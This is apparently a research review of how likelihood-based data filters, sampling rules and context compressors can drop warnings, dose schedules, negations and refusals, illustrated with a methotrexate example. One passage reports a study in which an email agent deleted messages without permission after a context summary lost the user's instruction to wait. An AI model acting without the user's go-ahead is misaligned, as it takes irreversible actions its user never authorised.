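Something like this seems to have happened to specialist text in the Pile. When Ankner and colleagues kept the high-perplexity half, the shares of biomedical papers from PubMed Central, scientific papers from ArXiv and code from GitHub all fell by at least a factor of three, while the shares of two web collections nearly doubled. Since the filter kept half of the data, a threefold fall in a domain's share means that only about a sixth of its text survived. The filter discarded predictable documents, so much of this specialist text was presumably easy for the reference model to predict. This filter removed medical text by selecting for surprising text, whereas the usual worry is that filters remove it by selecting for predictable text.

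A filter that prefers predictable text can favour specialist pages. Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used that page to identify each site's topic. They tested ten filters, including a Wikipedia-based perplexity filter like CCNet's, on another page from each site. When they kept only the 10% of pages with the best perplexity scores, they retained 24% of pages from legal sites and 20% from research and university sites. When they discarded the worst 10%, they removed 23% of pages from online stores and 21% from a group of sites about products and quality.

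Legal prose did well under this filter, perhaps because its style resembles an encyclopedia's. Product pages did badly, and some of them may carry safety information. The low-scoring pages that the researchers read often listed product names or specifications, as a page on a ladder's safe load might. But the researchers didn't check whether the pages the filter removed contained warnings.

None of these studies counted how many warnings, doses, legal exceptions or refusals a perplexity filter removed. The closest figures are for whole domains. Even if a domain's share falls by two-thirds, that figure doesn't show whether the removed documents contained anything missing from those that remain.

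### Word frequencies in place of perplexity

Computing perplexity for billions of documents is expensive. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, replace it with statistics about how common a document's tokens are, which requires no language model. The first step is to count how often each token $x$ occurs in the whole collection and divide by the total number of tokens, which gives its overall frequency $p(x)$. Each document $d$ then gets two scores:

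$$\mu_d = \text{mean of } \log p(x_i), \qquad \sigma_d = \text{standard deviation of } p(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ runs over the tokens in the document. The filter discards the documents whose scores lie farthest from the median in either direction.

The method relies on an observation from linguistics that well-formed prose has fairly steady proportions of grammatical words such as "the" and "is", which are very common, and words that carry the subject matter, which are less common. A page of blank lines has too many common tokens, and a list of keywords has too few.

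Seo and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on half of a 6-billion-token sample of Dolma. Across 20 benchmarks, where guessing scores 0, the average score was 5.8 with no further filtering, 8.2 with a perplexity filter and 9.2 with the frequency filter. The frequency filter took 15 minutes, while the perplexity filter took 216 hours of GPU time. The models were small and their scores were low, so the ranking may not hold for a large commercial model. On symbolic problem solving, the unfiltered data scored highest at 13.2, followed by the frequency filter at 11.1 and the perplexity filter at 7.9. The researchers suggest that both filters removed some of the small amount of code and mathematics in the collection.

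The filter is based on the assumption that rare text is mostly noise. Seo and colleagues describe the rarest tokens as mainly accidental, including stray fragments of other languages. When they added Chinese text equal to 1% of the English text, the filter classified nearly all of it as outliers. Once the Chinese text exceeded 20%, the filter flagged it about as often as random selection would. They regard this sensitivity to quantity as an advantage, because a model can't learn a language from a few examples. But the filter could also remove a short collection of guidance on a rare poison because there is so little of it, even though a model might be able to learn from it.

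They also tested rare terminology directly. They took 1,000 passages of 512 tokens with typical frequency scores and inserted invented terms, each made of two rare tokens. Every passage stayed within the middle half of the ranking with six insertions, 91% did with eight, and 67% did with nine. For comparison, the title of a Wikipedia article appears on average 1.09 times in a passage of that length.

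This is good evidence that a methotrexate leaflet in ordinary prose would pass the filter, but weaker evidence that a dosage table would, since a table might name dozens of drugs and contain hardly any function words. Seo and colleagues report that many of the outliers on $\sigma_d$ were lists of nouns without sentence structure, and a dosage table may score similarly.

The scores also ignore word order, so "weekly, never daily" and "daily, never weekly" would score the same. Perplexity can differ between the two phrases, even if only slightly.

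### Evidence from other quality filters

Researchers have studied other quality filters more closely than perplexity filters, but their findings may not apply to perplexity filters. Many of these other filters are classifiers, models trained on examples to separate good text from bad. Lucy and colleagues compared a classifier with a perplexity filter, both trained on Wikipedia, and found only a weak correlation (0.38) between the two filters' average scores for different topics.

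A classifier's results depend on its examples of good text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examines a filter like the one used for GPT-3 and points out that many filters use Wikipedia, books and news as examples of good text. The filter was more likely to rate text from high school newspapers as high quality if it came from a wealthier, more educated or urban area. Seo and colleagues trained a classifier whose good examples were mostly questions and answers. It gave a news item about donations of masks and money during the Covid-19 pandemic a 0% chance of being high quality.

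The most direct evidence on dialect comes from *Data Caricatures*, in which Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web text that an automatic tool had labelled as African American Language or White Mainstream English. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the African American Language. The 16 included classifiers, perplexity models and language models prompted to rate text, so this result doesn't show how much perplexity contributed.

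The labels are also doubtful. In a check on another web collection, native speakers found features of African American Language in only 31% of the texts the tool gave a probability of 0.8 to 0.9, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the mislabelled documents were lists of search terms and artists' names. The filter test used texts with a probability of at least 0.8, so some of the gap may come from filters correctly rejecting keyword lists.

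A general measure of quality can be a poor guide for selecting medical training text. In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained French medical models on web pages selected in different ways. The models were encoders, which learn by filling in hidden words and are used to label text rather than write it. Models trained on pages with high educational-quality scores achieved a combined result of 59 out of 100 on seven medical tasks, compared with 45 for those trained on unfiltered medical pages. Selecting pages by the share of their characters in medical terms raised the result to 78, and requiring both gave 81.

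The tasks mostly involved finding medical terms and sorting documents by specialty, which probably explains why pages full of terminology helped. The same filter could be harmful if used to select training data for a chatbot that advises patients. A warning such as "Taking it more often can kill you" contains no medical terms, so a page of plain warnings might score lower than a page of jargon.

### Choosing tuning examples by loss

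Developers also select tuning data by perplexity or by loss (here, average surprisal). Yu and colleagues reason that a model has already mastered examples with very low perplexity, and that those with very high perplexity contain more errors. The rule for maths solutions that Wang and colleagues studied keeps only the most likely examples.

In a chatbot's tuning data, different kinds of safety-critical text could fall at opposite ends of the perplexity ranking. An unusual warning about a drug interaction might have high perplexity, while a stock refusal might have very low perplexity. If 200 of 10,000 tuning examples are nearly identical refusals and all of them fall in the lowest 5%, discarding that 5% would remove 500 examples, including all 200 refusals.

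The harm from filtering out predictable refusals depends on whether the model would keep refusing without them. If it has already learned to refuse reliably, more examples add little. But tuning can make a model forget earlier behavior, so Li and colleagues deliberately keep low-perplexity text in the mix as a substitute for the original training data, which they don't have. They hold its share constant throughout this stage of training. The other team discards predictable examples because the model has already learned them. For refusals, keeping some seems safer, particularly when the rest of the tuning data rewards compliance.

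Neither team measured how its rule affected refusals or warnings, and neither set out to. Ankner and colleagues note that most research on pruning text by difficulty or loss concerns tuning data, so that literature may include a direct count of the refusals or warnings removed.

### When unfiltered data wins

With enough computing power, filtering may be unnecessary. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared training on all the text with training on five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. At first, the filtered data gave a lower loss on held-out text. But when models with at least 330 million parameters were trained for long enough, the full sample gave a lower loss than any filtered version.

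Adding documents with their words in random order also helped larger models in most cases, probably because even a shuffled document shows which words tend to occur together.

The researchers project that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would overtake training on one popular filtered version only at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. They extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens and tested only one type of model, without the later tuning that produces a chatbot.

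None of the five filters used perplexity. Four used simple rules or a language detector, and the fifth added a quality classifier. One of the rules discards any document with fewer than two occurrences of a few common words, such as "the", "of" and "with". This rule could discard a dosage table of drug names, numbers and units, even though it doesn't use a model's probabilities.

The result weakens the argument that developers must discard unusual documents to train a good model. It doesn't show that unfiltered models are safer, because the main measure was average loss on general and educational text. Unfiltered data also includes bad advice, such as any instruction for arthritis patients to take methotrexate daily. Mohri and colleagues expect that enough false statements would cause a model to learn falsehoods, although such statements seemed rare in their sample. For questions on medical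 genetics, they found an average of 2.8 documents that supported the correct answer and 0.23 that contradicted it.

### Keeping the documents that matter

The most direct remedy is to set a separate threshold for each domain. In the worked example, a cutoff of 55 for dosage tables would keep 79% of them, the same share as for general text. Developers first need a way to recognise the tables. Huang and colleagues used one classifier to find medical pages and another to sort them into 15 subdomains, then scored each page for educational quality and medical terms. They released the whole medical collection with these labels, so other developers can choose their own thresholds and reverse a bad choice, which they couldn't do if the documents had been deleted.

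The frequency filter has a similar remedy. Seo and colleagues added GitHub code to the text they used to calculate token frequencies, so that tokens common in code no longer looked rare. This took ten more minutes and raised the score on symbolic problem solving from 11.1 to 12.2. Adding drug labels to that text might also protect dosage tables, but this would need testing.

A quota sets a minimum share for a domain. Li and colleagues, for example, fixed the ratio of general to legal text at 4 to 6. After the cutoff at 30, a developer could restore the dosage tables to 1% of the documents by repeating each surviving table about 2.3 times, but the other 65% of the tables would still be missing. Ankner and colleagues also found little benefit from repeating data more than four times. It seems better to fill the quota before discarding anything, by taking the best-scoring tables until they reach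 the target share.

Developers could also exempt trusted sources, such as medicine regulators and official collections of statutes, from the perplexity cutoff. These documents would still need other checks, because scanning errors can change a dose and old guidance can be dangerous. A methotrexate leaflet from before 2019 may lack the warnings the European Medicines Agency introduced that year. Li and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by keeping legal documents from the past five years and giving priority to provisions still in force.

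Finally, someone should read a sample of the rejected documents, which is how Seo and colleagues discovered the news item at the bottom of their classifier's ranking. But a random sample of all rejects is an inefficient way to find rare content. In the worked example, dosage tables make up only about 3% of the discarded documents, so a reviewer reading 50 of them would expect to see one or two tables. Reviewers would notice the loss much sooner if they sampled each domain separately.

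## Choosing words and answers at generation time

A model may learn a warning in training and still never write it. Most samplers, the programs that pick each token, use truncation, which can make a word impossible to produce even though the model gave it some probability.

Developers truncate because sampling from the full distribution would pick improbable tokens too often. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reports that searching for the most probable text gave bland or repetitive writing, but also that models' probabilities have an "unreliable tail" of improbable tokens. Each is rare, but there are tens of thousands of them. If the tail holds 5% of the probability at each step, a 200-token answer will contain about ten tokens from the tail on average.

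### One unlikely word under six rules

Suppose a model is answering a patient with arthritis and has written "Take methotrexate". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that only seven words can come next, with these invented probabilities:

| once | weekly | as | exactly | only | daily | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

"Only" would probably lead to "only once a week", which stresses the schedule. "Daily" would begin an instruction that could kill the patient. Six common rules treat these two words as follows:

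- Temperature makes unlikely words rarer when it is below 1 and more common when it is above 1, but it never forbids them.
- Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable words.
- Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, adds words in order of probability until their total reaches $p$.
- Min-p sampling keeps words whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top word's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff here is 0.052.
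- A probability floor, or ε-sampling, keeps every word above a fixed probability $\epsilon$.
- Typical sampling, from *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), keeps words whose surprisal is close to the entropy, which is the average surprisal the model expects at that step. The entropy here is 1.40 (using natural logarithms), and "weekly", at 1.61, is the closest word. The rule adds words in order of closeness until their total probability reaches a limit $\tau$.

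After truncating, the sampler rescales the remaining probabilities.

| Rule | Setting | Words kept | Chance of "only" | Chance of "daily" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | | 7 | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Temperature | 0.5 | 7 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Temperature | 2 | 7 | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| Top-k | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k | 5 | 5 | 4.2% | 0 |
| Top-p | 0.9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p | 0.95 | 5 | 4.2% | 0 |
| Min-p | 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
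| Min-p | 0.05 | 6 | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Floor | 0.0009 | 7 | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Floor | 0.05 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical | 0.9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical | 0.95 | 5 | 4.2% | 0 |

Three of these settings allow "only" and block "daily" because their cutoffs happen to fall between 3% and 4%. If the two probabilities were swapped, they would allow "daily" and block "only".

Typical sampling can also discard the most probable word for being too predictable. With $\tau$ at 0.3, it would keep "weekly" and "as" and drop "once".

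A variant of the floor adapts to the model's uncertainty. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) calls it η-sampling and sets the cutoff at

$$\eta = \min\left(\epsilon,\ \sqrt{\epsilon}\,e^{-h}\right)$$

where $h$ is the entropy and $\epsilon$ is typically about 0.0009. In the example the second term is 0.0074, so the cutoff stays at 0.0009. It starts to fall only when the entropy exceeds 3.5, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 33 equally likely words.

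Temperature also changes which words pass a cutoff if the sampler applies temperature first. At a temperature of 2, top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps six words, including "daily", instead of four. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that at a temperature of 10, the accuracy of top-k, top-p and min-p sampling on maths problems fell almost to zero. The paper's alternative cuts the ranked list at the steepest drop in the model's raw scores, giving more weight to drops near the top. Temperature doesn't move this cutoff, but the cutoff can be strict, and in the methotrexate example it would leave only "once".

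Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) gave a theoretical argument for cutoffs in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They proved that discarding tokens below some probability can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability, meaning that it could come next. This protects against nonsense but not against "daily", which can follow "Take methotrexate" because some cancer regimens call for daily doses. The sampler may also discard words that could come next.

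### Choosing among whole answers

Beam search looks for an answer that is probable as a whole. It keeps a fixed number of partial answers, extends each with every possible next token, and keeps the extended answers with the highest total log-probability. With two partial answers, the search in the example would continue from "once" and "weekly". It would drop "only" at the first step and couldn't return to it, even if the words after "only" were almost certain.

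Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ complete answers and returns the one with the highest score. The score often comes from a reward model, but some systems use the answer's own probability. Scoring by probability can almost eliminate warnings when their wording varies. In the earlier example, six answers with a warning share 60% of the probability, and the single answer without one has 40%. The answer without a warning is returned if it appears even once among the $N$ samples. The returned answer therefore has a warning only if all $N$ samples do, which has a probability of $0.6^N$, or 36% for two samples, 13% for four and 1.7% for eight.

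The same rule favors a stock warning. If a single answer with a warning has 60% of the probability, the rule selects it whenever it appears among the samples, which happens 99.9% of the time with eight samples.

### How often truncation blocks words that people use

In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often truncation would block words that people wrote. They ran 5,261 passages of fiction, Wikipedia articles and news through five open models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. At each token, they checked whether a sampler would have allowed the writer's choice, given the text before it.

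Top-k sampling would have blocked about 18% of the writers' tokens at $k = 10$ and 8% at $k = 50$. Top-p sampling at 0.9 would also have blocked about 8%. The writer's token was usually the model's first or second choice, but a few tokens ranked so low that the average rank was between 50 and 155, depending on the type of text.

In a further analysis, the researchers compared these rules with floors and typical sampling, and the figures for the older rules were slightly higher than in the main analysis.

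| Rule | Setting | Human tokens blocked | Average number of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 10 | 18.8% | 10 |
| Top-k | 50 | 8.1% | 50 |
| Top-p | 0.9 | 8.8% | 86 |
| Floor (ε) | 0.0009 | 6.7% | 44 |
| Floor (ε) | 0.0003 | 4.2% | 91 |
| Adaptive floor (η) | 0.0009 | 5.3% | 89 |
| Typical | 0.9 | 8.8% | 91 |
| Typical | 0.2 | 54.9% | 8 |

In every model, both kinds of floor had a setting that blocked fewer human-written tokens than top-p sampling at 0.9 while keeping fewer candidate tokens on average. The reduction ranged from 23% to 38%. Typical sampling did no better than top-p sampling at the same retained probability, and its strictest setting blocked more than half of the human-written tokens.

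Garcés Arias and colleagues attribute the advantage of probability floors to positions where many words are plausible, because a floor does not limit how many words it keeps. Floors may also have an advantage where the model is confident. If "once" had a probability of 0.92 and "only" had 0.04, top-p sampling at 0.9 would keep "once" alone, while a floor of 0.0009 would keep both. This could help when a warning interrupts a predictable sentence.

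Across the truncation rules, the share of human tokens blocked was close to the share of probability removed. For example, a sampler that removes 8% of the probability blocks about 8% of the tokens in human text. The study therefore doesn't show that truncation blocks human words more often than their probabilities imply.

That loss is greater for content words, such as nouns, verbs and numerals, than for function words, such as "the" and "of", though. In a separate analysis of 600 passages with three sizes of GPT-2, a model family from 2019, top-k sampling with $k = 10$ blocked 42.4% of tokens in content words and 12.0% of tokens in function words. Raising $k$ to 50 lowered the rates to 24.4% and 2.7%.

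The breakdown by word class roughly indicates which safety-critical words the sampler might block. The sampler blocked 54.5% of tokens in adverbs, a class that includes "never" and "only", and 47.7% in numerals, which include the numbers in doses. It blocked only 6.7% in particles. The tagging scheme counts "not" as a particle, but it also counts the "to" in "to take", so the low rate may be a poor measure of how often the sampler blocked negation.

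These results don't measure how often truncation removes a warning. The passages included no clinical text, and the researchers didn't count warnings, doses or refusals. A common adverb in a dosing instruction could be far more predictable than an adverb in a novel. Chat models also tend to give certain responses, such as referring patients to a doctor, that may be much less predictable under GPT-2.

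Compounding the rates over a whole warning would also be wrong. If each token in a 20-token warning had an independent 8% chance of being blocked, the exact wording would be possible only 19% of the time. But Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that exclusions can depend on one another, and a model that can't use one wording may use another, so the real loss could be much smaller.

### Are likely answers more often correct?

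If probable answers were usually correct, losing some unusual wording might be acceptable. Zenn and Geiping tested whether they are, using models of up to about 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families. They used eight ways of generating answers and up to 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks, and compared probability with correctness at four levels.

| What they compared | What they found |
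|---|---|
| Answers to different questions in one dataset | Likelier answers were often more accurate, especially in maths |
| Settings of one generation method | Settings that gave likelier answers didn't reliably give more accurate ones |
| Different generation methods | No method reliably beat ordinary sampling at a low temperature |
| Repeated answers to the same question | Correlations centred on zero, except in maths |

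The top and bottom rows are compatible. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times, with log-probabilities near −20, and gets nine right. It answers a hard question ten times, with log-probabilities near −60, and gets three right. Across all twenty answers, those with higher log-probabilities are more often correct. But among the ten answers to the hard question, the one with the highest log-probability may be no more likely to be correct than one chosen at random.

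The results for MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, follow this pattern. Across questions, likelier answers were somewhat more often correct, though the relationship was weaker than in maths. Among answers to the same question, the average correlation between likelihood and correctness was about zero. Grading checked only whether the answer chose the right option, so the results don't measure whether the explanation included a necessary warning.

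The result was different on IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions. Before post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, models were less likely to follow the instructions when their answers were more probable. Zenn and Geiping suggest that these models had seen few examples of instructions, or that they couldn't distinguish likely text from likely text that broke the formatting rules. After post-training, the correlation was small and positive. "End with a warning about daily use" is a similar kind of instruction, so a high probability from a raw model may be a sign that the warning is missing. However, the correlation is across different prompts, so it doesn't show that picking the likeliest answer to one prompt would remove its warning.

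Zenn and Geiping sampled 32 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.25. Answers sampled at such a low temperature tend to be similar, which may have hidden some of the relationship. The correlation was more positive for questions that the model usually got right, so ranking answers by probability seems to help most when there are few wrong answers to avoid.

In voting, a system draws several answers and returns the most common conclusion. Giving likelier answers more votes often did worse than counting every answer equally. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, also found equal votes the most robust choice. In their tests of a half-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, going from two answers to eight raised the accuracy of voting from 29.6% to 41.3% with ordinary sampling at a temperature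 of 0.6, but only from 35.1% to 36.9% with beam search. A likely reason is that beams tend to be near copies of one another.

### The case for cutting the tail

A needed warning may be improbable, but a good model also gives a low probability to most wrong words, which far outnumber the right ones at almost any point in an answer. A rule that keeps every unlikely word available therefore also allows errors such as invented drug interactions and tenfold overdoses.

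*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for this in reasoning tasks. It defines a model's confidence at each step as the probability of its top token. Several popular samplers allow more tokens when confidence is low, on the theory that low confidence means many continuations are valid. Li and colleagues found that it usually meant the model was about to make a mistake. Solutions to maths problems were less accurate when they contained more tokens with a probability below 0.1.

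In one experiment, the model sampled only at steps where its confidence fell within a certain range and took the top token everywhere else. Sampling at the least confident steps didn't improve the accuracy of a majority vote, and it added few distinct answers. The largest gains came from sampling at confidence levels between 0.3 and 0.6.

Their simplest remedy takes the top token whenever confidence is below 0.3. Another, Calibrated-TopK, estimates how far down the ranking it is safe to go:

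1. Run the model over reference solutions. At each token, record the model's confidence and the rank it gave to the reference token.
2. Sort the steps into ten bands of confidence. For each band, calculate how often the reference token held each rank.
3. During generation, find the band for the current step and allow tokens down to the lowest rank that was correct at least 5% of the time.

A third version replaces the bands with a curve. It estimates the chance that a token with probability $p$ is correct as

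$$\hat{c} = 10^{A} p^{B}$$

where $A$ and $B$ come from fitting a line to the logarithms of the recorded values. It then keeps tokens with an estimate of at least 0.05.

A small model with half a billion parameters, using a vote over 32 answers, got 38.6% of school maths problems right without truncation, 43.6% with top-p sampling and 47.1% with either calibrated rule. A plain floor of 0.05 achieved 46.7%, so most of the benefit came from cutting the tail of unlikely words rather than from calibration. η-sampling, which blocks relatively few of the words people write, reached only 41.0%.

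Larger models gained less from the low-confidence rule, which made almost no difference to accuracy on school maths at 3 billion parameters. On harder competition problems, it raised the share of correct answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 48.7% to 55.2% on the 2024 set and from 56.1% to 59.9% on the 2025 set. Voting over 32 answers removed most of this advantage. The advantage may be even smaller for the much stronger models of late 2026.

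Decoding methods that favour probable wording also did better on average in tests on medical text. Presacan, Nik and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation*, compared 11 decoding methods on translation, summarisation, question answering, dialogue and image captions. Beam search had the best average rank, while top-p, η- and top-k sampling had the worst. Min-p sampling ranked first for summaries, but the differences between methods on that task weren't statistically significant.

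The study used only 100 examples per task and mainly scored answers by how many words they shared with a reference text. Methods without randomness had a median advantage of 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1. Word overlap, like the similarity measures discussed earlier, barely changes when "daily" replaces "weekly". Presacan and colleagues say that the choice of method could lead to unsafe dosage recommendations, but they didn't count how many occurred. Beam search also does badly when there is no single reference to match. In human ratings analysed by Garcés Arias and colleagues, open-ended text from beam search scored 2.0 out of 5, the lowest of the methods compared, while human writing scored 3.26.

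The disagreement is largely about what low confidence means. When a maths problem has one right answer, a model that spreads its probability over many tokens probably can't produce that answer reliably, but a warning can be worded well in many ways, so the same spread may be harmless. Li and colleagues limit their argument to reasoning tasks and say correctness matters more than diversity when there is a single correct solution.

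A medical answer mixes both situations, and calibration doesn't separate them. In the methotrexate example, "only" and "daily" have adjacent ranks in the same band of confidence. Calibrated-TopK uses how often the word at rank five or six was correct in the reference solutions, but not which word holds that rank now. It might allow both words, block both, or allow one and block the other by chance. If the reference solutions contained no warnings, it would also have no data on where warnings belong.

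### What to do in practice

Hard truncation suits output with one correct form, such as a calculation or a dose copied from a label. A low temperature or a probability floor near 0.05 would be a reasonable starting point. This should remove many gross errors, but it can't show which of several similarly likely answers is right. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.35 to a weekly dose of 15 mg, 0.32 to 10 mg, 0.28 to 20 mg and 0.01 to 150 mg. A floor of 0.05 removes the overdose and leaves the other three. Taking the most likely token gives 15 mg every time, which may still be wrong for the patient.

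For explanations, where many wordings are acceptable, a low probability floor of 0.0003 to 0.0009 seems better than a small $k$ or a strict top-p setting. The temperature should stay near 1 or below unless the sampler applies the floor before raising the temperature. A low floor also lets in more errors, so it makes the most sense when something else will check the answer.

When a system draws several answers, it should check them for required content before ranking them. In the example with six wordings, picking the likeliest of eight answers returns a warning 1.7% of the time. But at least one of the eight contains a warning 99.9% of the time, so a reliable check could nearly always find one. For questions with a short, definite answer, giving each drawn answer one vote is usually safer than picking the most probable answer. Probability may be more useful for deciding which questions to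 send to a person, since it helps distinguish questions the model answers well from those it answers badly. Developers would need to test this on their own questions first.

If a warning must always appear, the most dependable method is to add it outside the sampler, because no sampling rule can guarantee a low-probability warning. For example, ordinary software can attach approved text to every answer about methotrexate. However, fixed text can't adapt to an unusual patient and may contradict the answer above it.

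Doses also need a check outside the sampler, against a drug label or the patient's prescription. The check has to cover the whole instruction, because the simpler approach of forbidding the token "daily" would also prevent the model from writing "never daily". It also has to account for the patient's disease, because a daily dose that could kill someone with arthritis may be correct for someone with cancer.

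## Compressing context by discarding predictable words

A warning can also disappear before the model starts writing. Chat systems and agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as email) work from a context of documents, earlier answers, instructions and reasoning. Long contexts take a lot of computation to process and eventually exceed the model's limit, so developers compress them. The model then writes its next answer from the shorter version and can't reliably repeat a warning that compression removed.

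*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that reviewed an inbox. The user asked it to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, a language model summarised it, and the agent carried on from the summary. The agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions after the summary and in none before it. In 28 of those 30 sessions, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

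That experiment used a summarising model as its compressor. Some other compressors use a classifier trained to pick out important words, while others score words by surprisal and discard the predictable ones. Only experiments on surprisal-based compressors directly test whether discarding words by likelihood loses safety-critical content.

### Selective Context and LLMLingua

Selective Context, published in 2023, works as follows:

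1. Run a small language model over the text and record the surprisal of each token.
2. Score each unit of text, which may be a token, a phrase or a sentence, by the surprisal of its tokens.
3. Remove the lowest-scoring units until the text reaches the target length.

LLMLingua, from the same year, adds a budget and works in stages:

1. Divide the token budget among the parts of the prompt, and choose which worked examples to keep.
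2. Split the remaining text into segments.
3. Score the tokens in one segment with a small language model and remove the most predictable ones.
4. Move to the next segment, then join the shortened segments together.

Working one segment at a time lets the algorithm account for words it has already removed. A later version, LongLLMLingua, also uses the reader's question when it scores the text. LLMLingua-2 replaces surprisal with a classifier trained on examples that GPT-4 had shortened.

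The model that scores the text is often different from the model that receives the compressed version. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran Selective Context with GPT-2 and LLMLingua with Llama 2, then gave the compressed text to newer models. The second model may not be able to restore a word that the first could predict.

### A methotrexate instruction compressed by hand

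Take the instruction "Do not take methotrexate daily unless your oncologist prescribes it." Suppose that it comes late in a leaflet about several drugs, which has already used "do not" and "unless your doctor" many times. The surprisals, in bits, might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Do | not | take | methotrexate | daily | unless | your | oncologist | prescribes | it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
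| 2.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 9.8 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

A compressor that keeps the six most surprising words produces "Do take methotrexate daily oncologist prescribes". It keeps the rare drug name but drops "not", which has the lowest score in the sentence. Milder compression doesn't help much. Keeping eight of the ten words still drops "not", along with "it", and produces "Do take methotrexate daily unless your oncologist prescribes".

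The negation is at risk here because the warning is formulaic, unlike "weekly, never daily", where "never" was surprising.

Scoring whole sentences avoids this reversal, because the compressor must keep or remove "not" together with the words around it. The sentence above averages 2.86 bits per word. If the leaflet repeats it later, the second copy might average 0.3 bits per word, and the compressor can safely remove that copy if it keeps the first. These compressors are designed to remove such repetition, but they may also remove a stock warning about one drug because it looks like a repeat of a stock warning about another.

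### Compressing reasoning traces

Some models write out many reasoning steps before they answer. Developers shorten these steps and train models on the shortened versions, so the models learn to reason in fewer words.

*Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* gives an example of a surprisal-based compressor deleting critical symbols from the reasoning for a maths problem. When an ordinary language model scored the reasoning, the compressor removed the "3" from "1/3" and the letter for the speed of a river, both common symbols that later equations needed. The paper doesn't report how often this happens.

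The proposed remedy has two parts. The first is to train the scoring model on reasoning in which a stronger model has kept only the essential steps, with special attention to numbers and symbols. The second is to score each token by how much the question and the final answer help to predict it:

$$r_i = \mathrm{PPL}(y_i \mid y_{<i}) - \mathrm{PPL}(y_i \mid \text{question}, \text{answer}, y_{<i})$$

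Here $y_i$ is a token in the trace, $y_{<i}$ is the part of the trace before it, and the perplexity of a single token is 2 raised to its surprisal in bits.

The formula alone wouldn't keep the "not" in the methotrexate instruction. At 0.3 bits its perplexity is 1.23, and perplexity can't fall below 1, so its score can't exceed 0.23. "Methotrexate" has a perplexity of about 891. If the question names the drug and lowers that to 2, the score is 889. Any word that is predictable without the question must score close to zero or below. Keeping the "not" therefore requires training the scorer to assign it a lower probability, or protecting it some other way.

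The combined method did much better than LLMLingua in maths. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on full traces solved 90.2% of 500 problems. With traces cut to just under three-quarters of their length, it solved 86.4% with the combined method and 60.4% with LLMLingua. The combined method changed both the scoring model and the formula, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from protecting numbers.

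Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning the Unsurprising*, argue that a step's perplexity mainly reflects its fluency, which is a poor guide to whether the argument needs the step. In their method, a language model first removes obvious digressions from a reasoning trace. The method then removes the steps with the most predictable first tokens until the trace fits a length limit. On a set of hard programming problems, a model trained on the shortened traces solved 36.2% and wrote 23.5% fewer tokens than the strongest alternative.

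Removing whole steps avoids cutting a "not" out of the middle of a sentence. But the method could still remove a step such as "The patient has arthritis, so a daily dose is dangerous", because "The" is a predictable first word.

### Facts separated from their subjects

Three tests published in 2026 examined what compression loses, but only one included surprisal-based compressors. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant but Incomplete*, looked for compressed texts that keep a fact but lose the sentence needed to interpret it. For example, a compressed leaflet might keep "never take it daily" but lose the sentence that names the drug.

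They tested six compressors on the same 184 questions, each requiring two linked facts, and had each compressor keep 30% of the text. They counted a failure when the compressed text kept at least half the content words in the sentence containing the answer but fewer than half in the sentence linking that answer to the question.

| Compressor | How it scores text | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | Similarity in meaning to the question | 32.1% |
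| PartPrompt | Sentence structure, with help from a language model's probabilities | 47.8% |
| Selective Context | Surprisal | 51.6% |
| LLMLingua-2 | Trained classifier | 56.0% |
| DAC | Attention inside a model | 58.7% |
| LongLLMLingua | Perplexity, taking account of the question | 59.8% |

The surprisal-based compressors failed often, but so did the classifier and the attention-based method, so likelihood can't fully explain the failures. Hu and colleagues point out that none of the six methods has a rule for keeping linked pieces of text together. When they ranked sentences by surprisal, the linking sentences averaged the 47th percentile, only slightly below the answer sentences at the 54th.

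The test also says little about negations and conditions. It counts content words, so it would probably miss a deleted "not" or "unless".

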